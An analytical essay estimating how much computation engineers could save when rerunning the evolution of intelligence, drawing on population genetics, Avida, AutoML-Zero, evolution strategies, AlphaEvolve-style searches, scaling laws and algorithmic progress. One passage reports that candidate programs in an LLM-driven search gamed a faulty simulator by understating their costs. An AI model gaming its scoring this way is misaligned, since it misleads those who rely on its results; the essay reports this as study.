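Most selection has little to do with intelligence. Immune systems and parasites, for example, constantly evolve in response to each other, which uses up selection without increasing intelligence. Intelligence also has drawbacks, since a bigger brain burns more energy and takes longer to mature. Where most animals die young, a better ability to learn has little time to be useful. All this weakens selection for intelligence, so useful mutations spread slowly, which delays later mutations that build on them.

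Standard formulas from population genetics give a rough idea of how slowly a useful mutation spreads. In a population of a million, a mutation that gives its carriers 0.1% more offspring usually dies out by chance. If it survives, it takes about 28,000 generations to spread to the whole population. A breeder who could identify the carriers and double their number every generation would need 20 generations, which is roughly a thousand times faster. Engineers could not keep all of this speedup, because, as *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) points out, very strong selection uses up genetic diversity and so reduces progress in the long run.

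Evolution also gets stuck in local optima. Engineers can notice this and make the search explore more widely, or they can set a series of intelligence tests that gradually get harder.

Evolution is also wasteful because it repeats mutations that have reliably killed their carriers before. Engineers could keep a list of these mutations and avoid them, but this would save little computation when the carrier dies as an embryo. An embryo without a working brain does almost no neural computation, so it adds almost nothing to the 10^41 FLOP.

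The last item on Shulman and Bostrom's list may matter most. Evolution doesn't use the effect of one mutation to predict the effects of similar ones. If a slightly longer period of brain growth helps, an engineer would immediately try an even longer one, but evolution can't lengthen it further until the right mutation occurs.

These savings overlap, so we can't estimate each one separately and multiply the estimates. For example, a good series of intelligence tests would both strengthen selection for intelligence and help the search avoid local optima.

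### How much information selection can supply

Another approach is to estimate the most information selection could gain from each creature. Specifying one of four DNA letters takes two bits, so the three billion letters of the human genome hold at most 6 × 10^9 bits. Hledík and colleagues think the real content is probably far lower, because much of the sequence is to some degree random.

Researchers have disagreed about how fast selection can supply this information. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, restates his 1995 result that the rate is typically a small fraction of a bit per generation, even with sexual reproduction. MacKay (1999), in *Rate of Information Acquisition by a Species Subjected to Natural Selection*, found that sex allows a much higher rate. In his model, a genome is a row of G sites, each either right or wrong, and fitness is the number of right sites.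 Each generation, the population produces twice as many offspring as it can support, and the fitter half survives. The population gains about one bit per generation without sex, but can gain on the order of the square root of G bits with it.

Suppose that a genome has 10,000 sites and half of them are right. If the genes are well mixed, the number of right sites varies between individuals with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × ½ × ½) = 50. The fitter half is on average 0.8 standard deviations better than the whole population, so removing the less fit half raises the average by 40 right sites. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* explains the square root in the same way, using harmful mutations. Mating then shuffles the survivors' genes and restores most of the variation, so the next generation can gain nearly as much. The gain soon settles at about 31 sites per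 generation, then shrinks as the population nears perfection, which it reaches after about 250 generations. Without sex, good mutations in different individuals can't combine, so the population gains only about one site per generation and takes about 5,000 generations to gain the missing 5,000 sites.

Hledík and colleagues proved a more general limit:

information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

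Here N is the size of the population, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. C measures how much fitness varies. It is the average of w × log2(w), where w is an individual's fitness relative to the mean. If the better half of the population has two offspring each and the worse half has none, C is ½ × 2 × log2(2) = 1 bit. The limit for 1,000 asexual individuals is then 1,000 bits per generation. Selection can come close to the limit only when it is weak. Very strong selection gains about one bit per unit of C, however large the population. According to Hledík and colleagues, some earlier limits, including Worden's, were much stricter because they left out the role of chance.

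Testing takes up most of the computation in an evolutionary search, so the limit per test is more useful than the limit per generation. Dividing the limit per generation by the N tests in each generation gives k × C. If the better half survives, each candidate provides at most one bit of information, or two with sexual reproduction. This is plausible because selection reduces everything that happened in a creature's life to whether it reproduced.

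Evolution was nowhere near this limit. Baum's low estimate of 10^30 creatures works out to more than 10^20 for every bit in the human genome. Most of those creatures were adapting the genomes of other species, so they were not all wasted. But even if ten million species each had as much information in their genomes as humans do, evolution would have used more than 10^13 creatures per bit.

### A complex function in Avida

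These limits assume that fitness improves with every correct change, which real problems don't guarantee. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) tested how much this matters using Avida, a software platform in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. They wanted to see whether the programs would evolve EQU, a function that compares two strings of 32 bits and marks every position where they match. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write had 19 instructions.

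Each population started with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could copy itself but do nothing else. The instructions came from a set of 26. Programs that performed any of eight logic functions simpler than EQU got more processing time, by a factor of 2 for the easiest and 16 for the hardest. Performing EQU increased it by a factor of 32. After about 16,000 generations, 23 of 50 populations had evolved EQU.

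The researchers then ran 50 more populations in which only EQU earned a reward. None of them evolved it, even though they tried more genomes than the earlier populations, 21.5 million on average against 12.2 million. However, no particular simpler function was essential. When the researchers withheld the reward for one or two simpler functions, 34% of the populations still evolved EQU.

This result supports the idea that engineers could speed up evolution with a well-designed series of tests, but it gives only a lower bound on the benefit. None of the 50 attempts without rewards for simpler functions succeeded, but their true success rate could still be as high as 6%. After adjusting for the number of genomes tried, rewarding the simpler functions made the search at least 14 times as efficient, and possibly millions of times as efficient. Natural selection also rewarded many intermediate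 steps towards intelligence, so engineers would save computing power only to the extent that their tests guide evolution better than natural selection did.

The lineages also show that pruning harmful mutations can block the route to EQU. In one population, a mutation destroyed a simpler function and cut fitness by more than half. The next mutation produced EQU, and when the researchers reversed the harmful one, EQU disappeared. Three of the 23 populations that evolved EQU depended on a harmful mutation immediately before it appeared.

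### Learning algorithms from basic arithmetic

Rerunning the evolution of intelligence means finding systems that learn. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) tried this on a small scale by evolving programs with three parts, which set up the memory, make a prediction and learn from the correct answer. The search could fill each part with operations that people typically learn by high school, such as multiplying a number by a vector. It repeatedly picked a few programs at random, copied the best of them with a mutation and removed the oldest program in the population.

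The researchers first measured how rare good programs are. They chose a simple problem, fitting a straight-line relationship, and limited programs to a fixed length and only the necessary operations. Even so, only one random program in 10^7 did better than a standard method. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search. For harder problems, good programs could be as rare as one in 10^12, and evolution's advantage grew.

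When the data came from a small neural network, random search found nothing, but evolution found a 14-instruction program that was a neural network and learned by backpropagation, the standard method for training one. The researchers had again limited the search to operations that such a network uses.

They removed that restriction in a larger experiment, in which programs learned to distinguish two kinds of object in tiny images. Starting from empty programs, 13 of 20 runs produced a program that outperformed a simple hand-designed network on held-out tasks. On the full-size images, the best evolved program was 84.06% accurate, compared with 82.22% for the hand-designed network and 77.65% for a linear method. The researchers gave the hand-designed methods as much computation for tuning as they used to find and tune the evolved program.

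The search used 10,000 processor cores. The researchers report that each core tested 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second and that a typical run lasted five days, which comes to roughly 10^13 programs. Recognising programs that behave identically made the search four times as fast, and abandoning poor candidates early made it another five times as fast. Together, these two simple tricks saved 1.3 orders of magnitude.

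Real and colleagues acknowledge that their choices still limited what evolution could find. Programs had no loops, so evolution would have had to produce each layer of a many-layered network separately. The best program also fell well short of modern image recognition, which depends on techniques that the available instructions could not express.

### Whether evolved software has stalled

In *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that decades of work on evolutionary algorithms had not produced any non-trivial program from scratch without human help. He considered several explanations and concluded that evolving such programs with the methods people were using takes too much computation.

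AutoML-Zero evolved a real learning method from empty programs, but people chose the operations and the tasks, and the resulting program was tiny by the standards of ordinary software. Systems such as AlphaEvolve now evolve useful programs, but a language model trained on human code proposes the mutations, so they don't start from scratch either.

More importantly, this is the record we should expect if the evolution estimate is right. If each of AutoML-Zero's cores performed 10^10 FLOP/s, the whole search used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, more than 21 orders of magnitude less than 10^41. Failures at that scale are weak evidence about what a vastly larger search could do. But they are evidence against expecting simple engineering improvements to cut the computation needed by 20 orders of magnitude, because people have been making such improvements for decades and evolved software is still rare.

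### What a gradient adds

Evolution does not learn from similar mutations, a problem AI developers have largely solved for neural networks. A network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that set the strength of its connections. A survival score measures only how well one setting of all the parameters did, while the gradient gives the direction in which to change every parameter at once and how strongly each one affects the score.

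Backpropagation calculates the gradient by working backwards from the error through every step of the network's calculation. This usually takes about twice as much computation as running the network, however many parameters there are. Running the network once and calculating the gradient therefore takes about as much computation as three runs without a gradient.

A search without gradients can test a small random change to all n parameters at once. When n is large, a random direction is almost at right angles to the best one. The test shows only whether to step forwards or backwards along that direction, and the step makes on average 1/n as much progress as an equally careful step along the gradient. Matching one gradient step therefore takes about n tests. Since a gradient step takes about as much computing as three tests, the gradient is about n/3 times as efficient. That is a factor of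 about 300,000, or 5.5 orders of magnitude, for a network with a million parameters, and 8.5 orders of magnitude for one with a billion.

For a rerun of evolution, the relevant parameters are the letters of the genome. Synapses are far more numerous, but animals adjust them by learning during their lives, and the 10^41 FLOP already includes that computation. With three billion letters, a gradient would save at most nine orders of magnitude. Even this is unrealistic, because a gradient requires a score that changes smoothly with each parameter, and a DNA letter can't change by a small amount. The computer would also have to trace the effect of every letter through the growth of a brain and a lifetime of behaviour. Engineers would probably drop the genome and apply gradients directly to the networks, but that would no longer be a rerun of evolution.

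### Evolution strategies on neural networks

Experiments suggest that the factor of n/3 is often much too high. Evolution strategies make many copies of a network, add random noise to each copy's parameters and score them all. They then move the original's parameters towards the noise that scored well, and so estimate the gradient from scores alone.

*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans et al., 2017) compared this approach with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards and uses gradients to adjust its network. On Atari games, evolution strategies needed 3 to 10 times as much playing experience, but each step took about a third as much computation, which made up for part of the difference. In one hour on 720 processor cores, evolution strategies beat the published one-day results of a leading gradient-based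 method on 23 games and did worse on 28.

The number of parameters mattered so little partly because many were redundant. Salimans and colleagues give the example of a linear model that receives every input twice. This doubles the number of parameters but makes the problem no harder, and an evolution strategy does just as well as before if the noise is adjusted to match.

Reinforcement learning is also a weak baseline for measuring the waste in blind search, because it often learns from a single score at the end of a game, which makes its own gradient a noisy estimate. OpenAI, where the researchers worked, reported that evolution strategies could be up to 1,000 times slower than backpropagation at learning to recognise handwritten digits, a task in which the program is given the right answer for every training image. The measured advantage of gradients in these experiments therefore ranges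 from almost nothing to a factor of 1,000.

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) successfully used evolution strategies to fine-tune large language models (adapt trained models to particular tasks). Many researchers had still believed that the method would fail on models with billions of parameters. The team adjusted all the parameters directly, without first reducing the problem to fewer dimensions, and concluded that the method is a viable alternative to reinforcement learning. If every parameter had mattered equally, their search would have needed something like a billion tests to match one accurate gradient step.

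This is good evidence that the number of parameters alone doesn't determine how difficult a search is, but much weaker evidence that selection could have produced the models from scratch. Developers had already trained them with gradients on enormous amounts of text, where every word provides a correct answer to learn from. Fine-tuning starts close to a good solution, so many different small changes may help, whereas a rerun of evolution would have no comparable starting point.

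### From bits per trial to orders of magnitude

We can combine the limits from theory with the experiments to get a rough range for the saving. Suppose the search has to find all 6 × 10^9 bits that the human genome could hold, and that testing each candidate means running a brain at Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s. The total is then:

bits needed ÷ bits learned per test × length of test in seconds × 10^15 FLOP/s

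In theory, a test can supply one bit of information, but evolution in Avida and AutoML-Zero gained far less per test. Finding a program that occurs once in 10^7 random attempts takes 23 bits, and evolution in AutoML-Zero needed about two million tests to find one, which is about 10^-5 bits per test. In Avida, EQU typically depended on 28 instructions, worth at most 132 bits, and populations tried about 27 million genomes for each success. That is at most about 5 × 10^-6 bits per genome, close to the AutoML-Zero figure.

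| Length of each test | Bits per test | Total (FLOP) | Saving from 10^41, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 1 | 6 × 10^33 | 7 |
| 30 years | 10^-5 | 6 × 10^38 | 2 |
| 1 hour | 1 | 2 × 10^28 | 13 |
| 1 hour | 10^-5 | 2 × 10^33 | 8 |

Only the computation in the third row could be done within a year on today's largest data centre, and that row assumes a perfectly efficient search and a reliable one-hour test of intelligence. The test would need candidates that can show their abilities without a long childhood. The totals could be several orders of magnitude too high, because early candidates would have small brains and the genome probably holds much less than 6 × 10^9 bits. Simulating the environment and repeating any lucky evolutionary steps would increase the totals.

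A saving of 5 or 10 orders of magnitude therefore looks possible, though nobody has demonstrated either. A saving of 25 orders of magnitude from 10^41 FLOP does not look possible, because it would leave 10^16 FLOP, enough to run one human brain for ten seconds. Even if engineers found the right design at the first attempt, raising one candidate for 30 years would take 10^24 FLOP. That limits the saving to 17 orders of magnitude, unless the candidate learns with much less computation than a person does. A saving of 25 would be easier to reach from the top of Shulman and Bostrom's range, around 4 × 10^51 FLOP, but much of it would come from using a simpler model of the neuron.

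The weakest assumption in the table is that the yield per test stays at 10^-5 bits when the problem gets much harder. In Avida, the yield fell to zero in all 50 populations without intermediate rewards, and nobody knows which intermediate rewards would lead to general intelligence.

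## Replacing search with knowledge, theory and simulation

In the experiments with digital organisms and simple programs, blind selection learned about 10^-5 bits from each test. A researcher who already knows something about the answer can skip many of those tests, and in the simplest case we can calculate how many. If a random candidate works with probability p, finding one takes about 1/p trials. A correct hint that rules out half of the candidates, all of them bad, halves the number of trials. With k such hints, or k bits of correct guidance, the number falls to:

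trials = 1 ÷ (p × 2^k)

Cutting a search by a factor of ten takes about 3.3 bits of information, so cutting it by fourteen orders of magnitude takes about 47 bits, roughly what a computer uses to store six letters of text.

Forty-seven hints seems absurdly few, partly because the formula assumes that every hint is right. A yes-or-no hint that is right 90% of the time provides only about half a bit, so it takes 89 of them to provide 47 bits. A researcher who treated 47 such hints as certain would have a 0.7% chance of looking in the right place.

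The formula also applies only if failed trials provide no information, which is false for any search that keeps partial successes. For the earlier device with 20 parts of 10 possible types each, a random search takes about 10^20 trials, while a search in four stages of five parts takes at most 4 × 10^5. Telling the designer the right choice for all five parts of one stage provides 16.6 bits. This shortens the random search by a factor of 10^5 but the staged search by only 25%, because it removes one of the four stages.

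Other guidance shortens the search by far more than the simple model predicts from its number of bits. There are about 490 million ways to divide 20 parts into four groups of five, so it takes 29 bits to tell the designer which parts belong together. If the designer can test each group separately, this information turns the random search into the staged one. That shortens the search by 14.4 orders of magnitude, which would take 48 bits in the simple model.

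A general method can save even more computation. Take 100 independent linear equations with 100 unknowns, each of which is either 0 or 1. Trying every combination takes up to about 10^30 trials, but eliminating one unknown after another, as students learn in school, takes about a million steps. The method can be described on one page, and it saves more as the problem grows. A bit of guidance therefore doesn't save a fixed amount of computation, and the figure of 47 bits applies only to a search with no partial successes.

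### When thinking costs less than testing

A researcher should stop theorising when finding the next bit of guidance would take more resources than the trials it removes. In the simple model, each bit halves the number of trials, so if a search needs N trials that each take c units of resources, k bits save N × c × (1 − 2^-k). The first bit saves half of the total, the second a quarter and the tenth about a thousandth.

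We can compare the computing a language model uses to propose a candidate with the computing needed to test one. Running a model takes about two FLOP per active parameter for each token, so a proposal of 30,000 tokens from a model with 100 billion active parameters takes about 6 × 10^15 FLOP. In the AutoML-Zero search for learning programs, one test took perhaps one to five million FLOP, so a single proposal would have to replace more than a billion tests of blindly generated programs to save computing. But an hour-long test of a candidate with a human-sized brain takes 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP, and the proposal adds less than 0.2% to that. Tests in a rerun of evolution would need so much computing that even slightly useful suggestions would be worth generating.

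By the same rule, elaborate suggestions can be worse than simple ones. In an evolutionary search with a language model, the prompt is long because it contains the current program and some earlier ones. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* compares this with asking the model for a fresh program each time, with no history. An evolutionary proposal took 5.7 times as many tokens on average, so it had to be worth about 2.5 bits more to make up for the extra tokens. When both methods had the same number of tokens, evolution did at most 5% better in 12 of 15 comparisons. It did 23% to 28% better in the other three, which were all on one geometry problem where a good solution can be improved many times over. Evolution was still improving when the comparison stopped, while fresh sampling had levelled off, so more tokens would probably favour evolution.

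### Human text as stored knowledge

The largest shortcut so far is to train on what people have written. One of the largest published estimates for a training run is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4, which is 14.3 orders of magnitude below 10^41. Grok 4 did not meet the standard of matching people in virtually all cognitive domains, so the difference does not measure the computation saved in reaching human-level AI. However, the model could do many things that no animal except a human can.

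Training on text is so efficient because the model predicts each word and is then given the correct one. Training takes about six FLOP per active parameter for each token, or 6 × 10^11 FLOP for a model with 100 billion active parameters. The hour-long test of a human-sized brain takes six million times as much computation and provides at most one bit of information to an asexual search. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry up to 17 bits, though most carry far less because the model can partly predict them.

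Developers can also use human text without repeating the thinking that produced it. About 10^11 people have ever lived. If each person's brain had performed 10^15 FLOP/s for 30 years, the total would be about 10^35 FLOP. Writers recorded a small and unusually useful part of the results. Evolution produced the writers' brains, so a developer who trains on text is copying some of what evolution eventually led to instead of repeating the process.

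Copying is legitimate for someone who only wants to build the system. But the 14 orders of magnitude do not establish that engineers could have found intelligence with so little computation if they had no examples of it, and they are little help in estimating how much more computation it would take to go beyond what people have written down. Current language models already include this saving, so a forecaster who starts from them would count it twice by subtracting it again.

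*The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) gives some evidence about how much stored knowledge matters compared with careful reasoning. It describes an agent, built from a language model, whose task was to write a program that finds the short DNA patterns particular proteins bind to. The agent had to follow the scientific method. For each version of the program, it had to state a hypothesis, predict the score, write the code, run the test and explain any difference between the predicted and actual scores. Its program scored 0.842 on average across 132 proteins, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. STREME, a standard tool, scored 0.803 and took 11 times as long.

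Smith then tested ten versions of the procedure to see which steps had helped. Seven did no better than independent samples from the same model. The full scientific method did worse than those samples and used seven to eight times as many tokens. The best version gave the model only the problem, the required format and its last attempt. Smith concluded that the agent had been relying on knowledge the model gained in training. This is good evidence that the imposed procedure was useless for this task, but weaker evidence for his explanation, since he never varied what the model knew. The results also come from one person's study of a single task.

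### Language models that propose the changes

Google DeepMind's FunSearch was an early success for searches in which a language model writes the variants. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, used it to look for cap sets, which are sets of points in a grid with three positions along each dimension, in which no three points lie on a line. The eight-dimensional grid has 6,561 points, and the researchers estimated that a brute-force search would face about 3^1600, or 10^763, possibilities. FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in this grid, larger than any known before. The paper's results took on the order of a million samples from the model.

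People contributed to the saving of more than 750 orders of magnitude, so it should not all be credited to the model. FunSearch looked for short programs that generate cap sets. People had already written most of each program, and the model wrote only the function that gives each point a priority. The human-written part adds points one at a time, in order of priority, and skips any point that would complete a line, so every program produces a valid cap set, however bad the model's function is. People also helped after the search on a related problem, where they noticed that an evolved program treated certain coordinates symmetrically and used this to construct larger sets.

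FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve, needs thousands of samples where FunSearch used millions (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). It can change whole files of code, while FunSearch changed a single function. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method of its kind, which dated from 1969.

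In the simple model, a thousandfold drop in samples corresponds to about ten bits per success. Computation falls by less, because AlphaEvolve uses larger models and longer prompts. The comparison is also inexact because the two systems mostly worked on different problems. But needing fewer samples makes it practical to use much more computation to test each one. AlphaEvolve's developers say they can use about 100 hours of computing on one candidate, which would be impractical for a search that needed a million. The results got worse when they removed any one of the evolutionary loop, the information in the prompt, or the larger language model.

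Later systems have reduced the number of trials further, at least on geometry puzzles. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) beat AlphaEvolve's packing of 26 circles in a square after fewer than 150 program evaluations. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports ten new packing records for $28, with a single model call per step and no population of programs. In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), the model runs its own experiments between formal tests, so it can discard bad ideas before submitting them.

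Some of the knowledge in these searches comes from the people who write the prompts. ShinkaEvolve's prompt for the circle problem stated the best known result and suggested where to put the large circles and which software to use. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, ran ShinkaEvolve three times with those hints and three times with almost none. It reached its earlier result in all three runs with the hints, but in only one of the other three. Six runs are too few to establish that the hints helped, because a difference this large in their favour would occur by chance one time in five.

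Their other results are stronger. On nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem, independent samples from a language model did at least as well as ShinkaEvolve on four. A slightly more elaborate method, which showed the model some of its earlier working programs without favouring the best, did so on six. The researchers then rewrote one problem to make it easier to optimise and to allow a larger class of answers. AlphaEvolve had lowered the best known bound for this problem from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the rewrite, all three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

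In that case a person's decision about what to search mattered more than the search method. This fits the 20-part device, where knowing how to divide the parts helps far more than knowing some of them. It is also a reason not to apply these savings directly to intelligence. Experts had already worked out how to state all of these problems, and each had a quick, exact way to score an answer, whereas nobody has a comparable test for general intelligence.

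### Predicting large runs from small ones

Theory saves computation when it lets someone predict an expensive result from cheap ones. Scaling laws do this for neural networks. Developers score a language model by its loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. Part of the loss is irreducible, since text is never perfectly predictable. The rest falls as a power of the computation C used in training:

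reducible loss = constant × C^-a

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports an exponent a of 0.093 for small transformers, the design behind most current language models. Ten times the computation therefore removes about 19% of the reducible loss. Developers can fit this curve to small training runs and estimate how well a large one will do before starting it.

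Suppose a developer has 100 designs and wants to use the best. Training all of them at full size takes 100 full runs. If the developer tests each with a ten-thousandth of the computation of a full run, extrapolates the results and trains only the winner at full size, the total is 1.01 full runs. That is about a hundredth of the computation, provided the small tests are enough to identify the best design.

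Hyperparameter transfer applies the same idea to training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the network. The best setting often changes predictably with model size, so developers can tune small models and calculate the setting for a large one. Gundlach and colleagues similarly fitted a smooth curve relating model size to learning rate in their experiments.

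The revision of the scaling laws shows how a better theory can improve the use of computation. In 2020, researchers led by Jared Kaplan at OpenAI recommended using most additional computation for bigger models and relatively little for more data. In 2022, a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, a rule now called Chinchilla scaling after one of their models. Later researchers traced the earlier mistake to small test models, an incomplete count of their parameters and a poor choice of training schedule.

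Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the correction reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical level for notable models in 2023. With the old rule, the same performance would have taken 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP. Even a developer planning only one such run could therefore have used up to 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP on experiments to find the correction without increasing the total. The actual saving is uncertain because it is unclear how many developers followed the old rule.

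The old law fitted the small models it was based on, and it diverges from the new one only at larger scales. In an evolutionary search, a rule fitted to small brains could likewise mispredict the abilities of large ones.

### Learned stand-ins for simulation

Another way to save computation is to replace a detailed simulation with a neural network that predicts its outcome. The best-known example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. The direct method, molecular dynamics, calculates the forces on every atom and updates the atoms' positions about once per femtosecond (10^-15 seconds) of simulated time. Simulating a protein that folds in a millisecond therefore takes about 10^12 steps. With 50,000 atoms, including the surrounding water, and 1,000 FLOP per atom per step, the simulation takes about 5 × 10^19 FLOP.

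AlphaFold can predict the final shape of a typical protein in minutes on one GPU, using less than about 10^17 FLOP. With these round numbers, it reduces the computation per protein by nearly three orders of magnitude. If training took 10^22 FLOP, the computation saved would exceed that after about 200 proteins, and DeepMind has released predictions for more than 200 million.

AlphaFold, however, predicts only where the atoms end up, while molecular dynamics also follows how they get there. AlphaFold also learned from well over 100,000 structures that biologists had worked out in laboratories over several decades, so it is partly another case of stored knowledge. A network can't replace a simulation until it has enough correct examples to learn from.

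An ordinary simulation can also stand in for trials in the real world. Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to improve the rule that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. They scored each candidate in a simulator that replayed records of past workloads, which avoided testing thousands of bad rules on the live system. They then checked the winner on recent workloads not used in the search. After Google introduced the new rule, measurements across its data centres confirmed the simulated gain. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

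A stand-in has to be accurate for the candidates a search finds, which are often unlike anything its designers expected. One task in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* was to plan cheap data transfers over a network. The simulator took the price of each connection from the submitted plan instead of the real network, so some programs got high scores by understating their costs. Rerunning these programs gave the same false scores. In another task with a faulty scorer, more than a third of the candidates in the worst run shared one trick, which selection had spread.

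Simulating the environment may add anything from nothing to eight orders of magnitude to the computing power needed to rerun evolution, and a trained neural network could reduce that amount. The network might predict what a creature sees and feels after each movement, without calculating the soil and water around it. Selection would then strongly favour creatures that exploit errors in the predictions, so engineers would have to keep checking the network against a proper simulation.

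### How fast algorithms have improved

All of these methods improve algorithmic efficiency, meaning they reduce the computation a task needs. Researchers usually measure this progress as a compute-equivalent gain. If an old method needs C FLOP to reach a given result and a new method needs C/f, the gain is f.

A 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, with a yearly gain of 2.83-fold. At that rate, the total would take about 9.6 years to reach, while a period of eleven full years would imply a gain of 2.5-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues, who restate these results, put the gain at 2.1-fold a year. They also cite Whitfill, who argues that the total of 22,000 may be about ten times too high because better algorithms and bigger budgets arrived together.

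Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a faster rate of about sixfold a year, though the estimate is very uncertain. They used 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of ability, so they could compare models tested on different benchmarks. They accept that one number can't fully describe what a model can do.

The table compares these rates with one for image recognition. The last column shows how long a gain of 12.3 orders of magnitude would take at each rate. This is the gap between 10^41 FLOP and a year's computation by the largest AI data centre.

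| What improved | Gain per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Years to gain 12.3 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012–2019 (44-fold in total) | 1.7x | 0.23 | 52 |
| Language models, 2012–2023 (Gundlach and colleagues) | 2.1x | 0.32 | 38 |
| Language models, 2012–2023 (2024 study) | 2.8x | 0.45 | 27 |
| Language models on many benchmarks (2025 study) | about 6x | 0.78 | 16 |

The last column is arithmetic, not a forecast. The rates measure how fast the computation needed to train networks on pictures and text has fallen, and there is no reason to expect the same rates for evolving intelligence without examples. In other fields, algorithms have improved at closer to the pace of hardware. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites Katja Grace's study of areas including chess, Go and physics simulation, where better algorithms contributed 50% to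 100% as much as better hardware. Grace considered her figures optimistic, because researchers are more likely to keep good records in areas where progress is fast.

### Gains that depend on scale

To find out which ideas had produced the gains, Gundlach and colleagues changed one component of a small transformer at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same loss. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Multiplying the separate gains from the studied improvements, including the switch to transformers, gave a factor of 21.7, but all the improvements together gave only 7.9. Adding the separate savings in orders of magnitude would therefore give 1.3 instead of the true 0.9, even though each saving had been measured correctly.

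The largest gain came from replacing LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, with transformers, which can process a whole passage at once during training. This gain grew with computation. In the experiments, transformers were 7.9 times as efficient as LSTMs at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a better one. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the advantage is 352-fold, even for transformers trained with the old scaling rule. This advantage and the 3.7-fold gain from Chinchilla scaling together account for 88% of the improvement the researchers could explain, measured in orders of magnitude.

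The extrapolation is very long. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the researchers fitted their curves to runs from 10^16 FLOP upwards, about six orders of magnitude below the 2023 budget. A small error in the exponent would change the factor of 352 considerably. Better settings for the LSTMs might also narrow the gap, since few people have studied how to scale them. The general finding is more certain than the exact number, because the advantage already grew within the range the researchers tested.

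If most of the gains depend on scale, a yearly rate of algorithmic progress partly measures how fast computing budgets grew. A researcher limited to 10^16 FLOP may have gained only a factor of about 20 over the whole period, while one with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP gained a factor of 3,360. The rate also depends on which algorithm is used as the baseline. Mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each token, appear to gain 63% a year over LSTMs as computing budgets rise, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays constant at a factor of two.

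Scale also affects which ideas researchers can recognise as useful. An idea that helps only large models looks worthless in a small experiment, so a team without much computing power may discard it. In such cases reasoning works together with computation and can't simply replace it.

### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that building human knowledge into AI programs helps at first but often gets in the way later. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers had tried to put their own understanding of the subject into their programs, which they found satisfying, but general methods that could use more computation later did much better. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit.

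Much of the evidence above supports him. Smith's agent did better without the scientific method he had imposed on it, and simple sampling often matched elaborate evolutionary systems. Language models learn grammar and chemistry from data, without linguists or chemists writing that knowledge in. Designing the parts of a mind by hand probably won't save twelve orders of magnitude of computation.

But the lesson is about knowledge of specific domains that developers build into a system by hand. The transformer is a general method that uses computation well, and somebody had to think of it. Scaling laws contain no facts about grammar or vision, yet they save computation on both. Human text contains an enormous amount of knowledge, which became useful once developers had a general method for learning from it.

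The lesson also depends on computation getting cheaper. If price-performance keeps improving at its recent rate of 49% a year, a trick that cuts computation by a factor of ten gains as much as waiting 5.8 years. A team that took ten years to build in the trick would have done better to wait and use a simpler method. But someone who is short of computing power by twelve orders of magnitude can't rely on waiting, especially if conventional chips have only about three orders of magnitude of improvement left. General ideas that save computation are much more useful in that position than they were to the researchers Sutton had in mind, who could count on hardware getting cheaper for decades.

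### Limits from complexity theory

Complexity theory studies how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. For a large class of problems, called NP-hard, nobody knows a method that avoids explosive growth in the worst case, and most experts believe there is none. A standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. If designing an intelligent system is a problem of this kind, perhaps reasoning cannot replace the search.

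The essayist Gwern answers several arguments of this type in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. In one, the writer Ramez Naam supposes that the work needed to design a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could do twice the work, but that would produce a mind only √2, or 1.4, times as intelligent as the team, which is 70% as intelligent as the AI itself. Gwern replies that the AI could get 100% by copying itself. A more serious problem is that Naam holds the amount of computation fixed, whereas a designer who meets diminishing returns can often use more.

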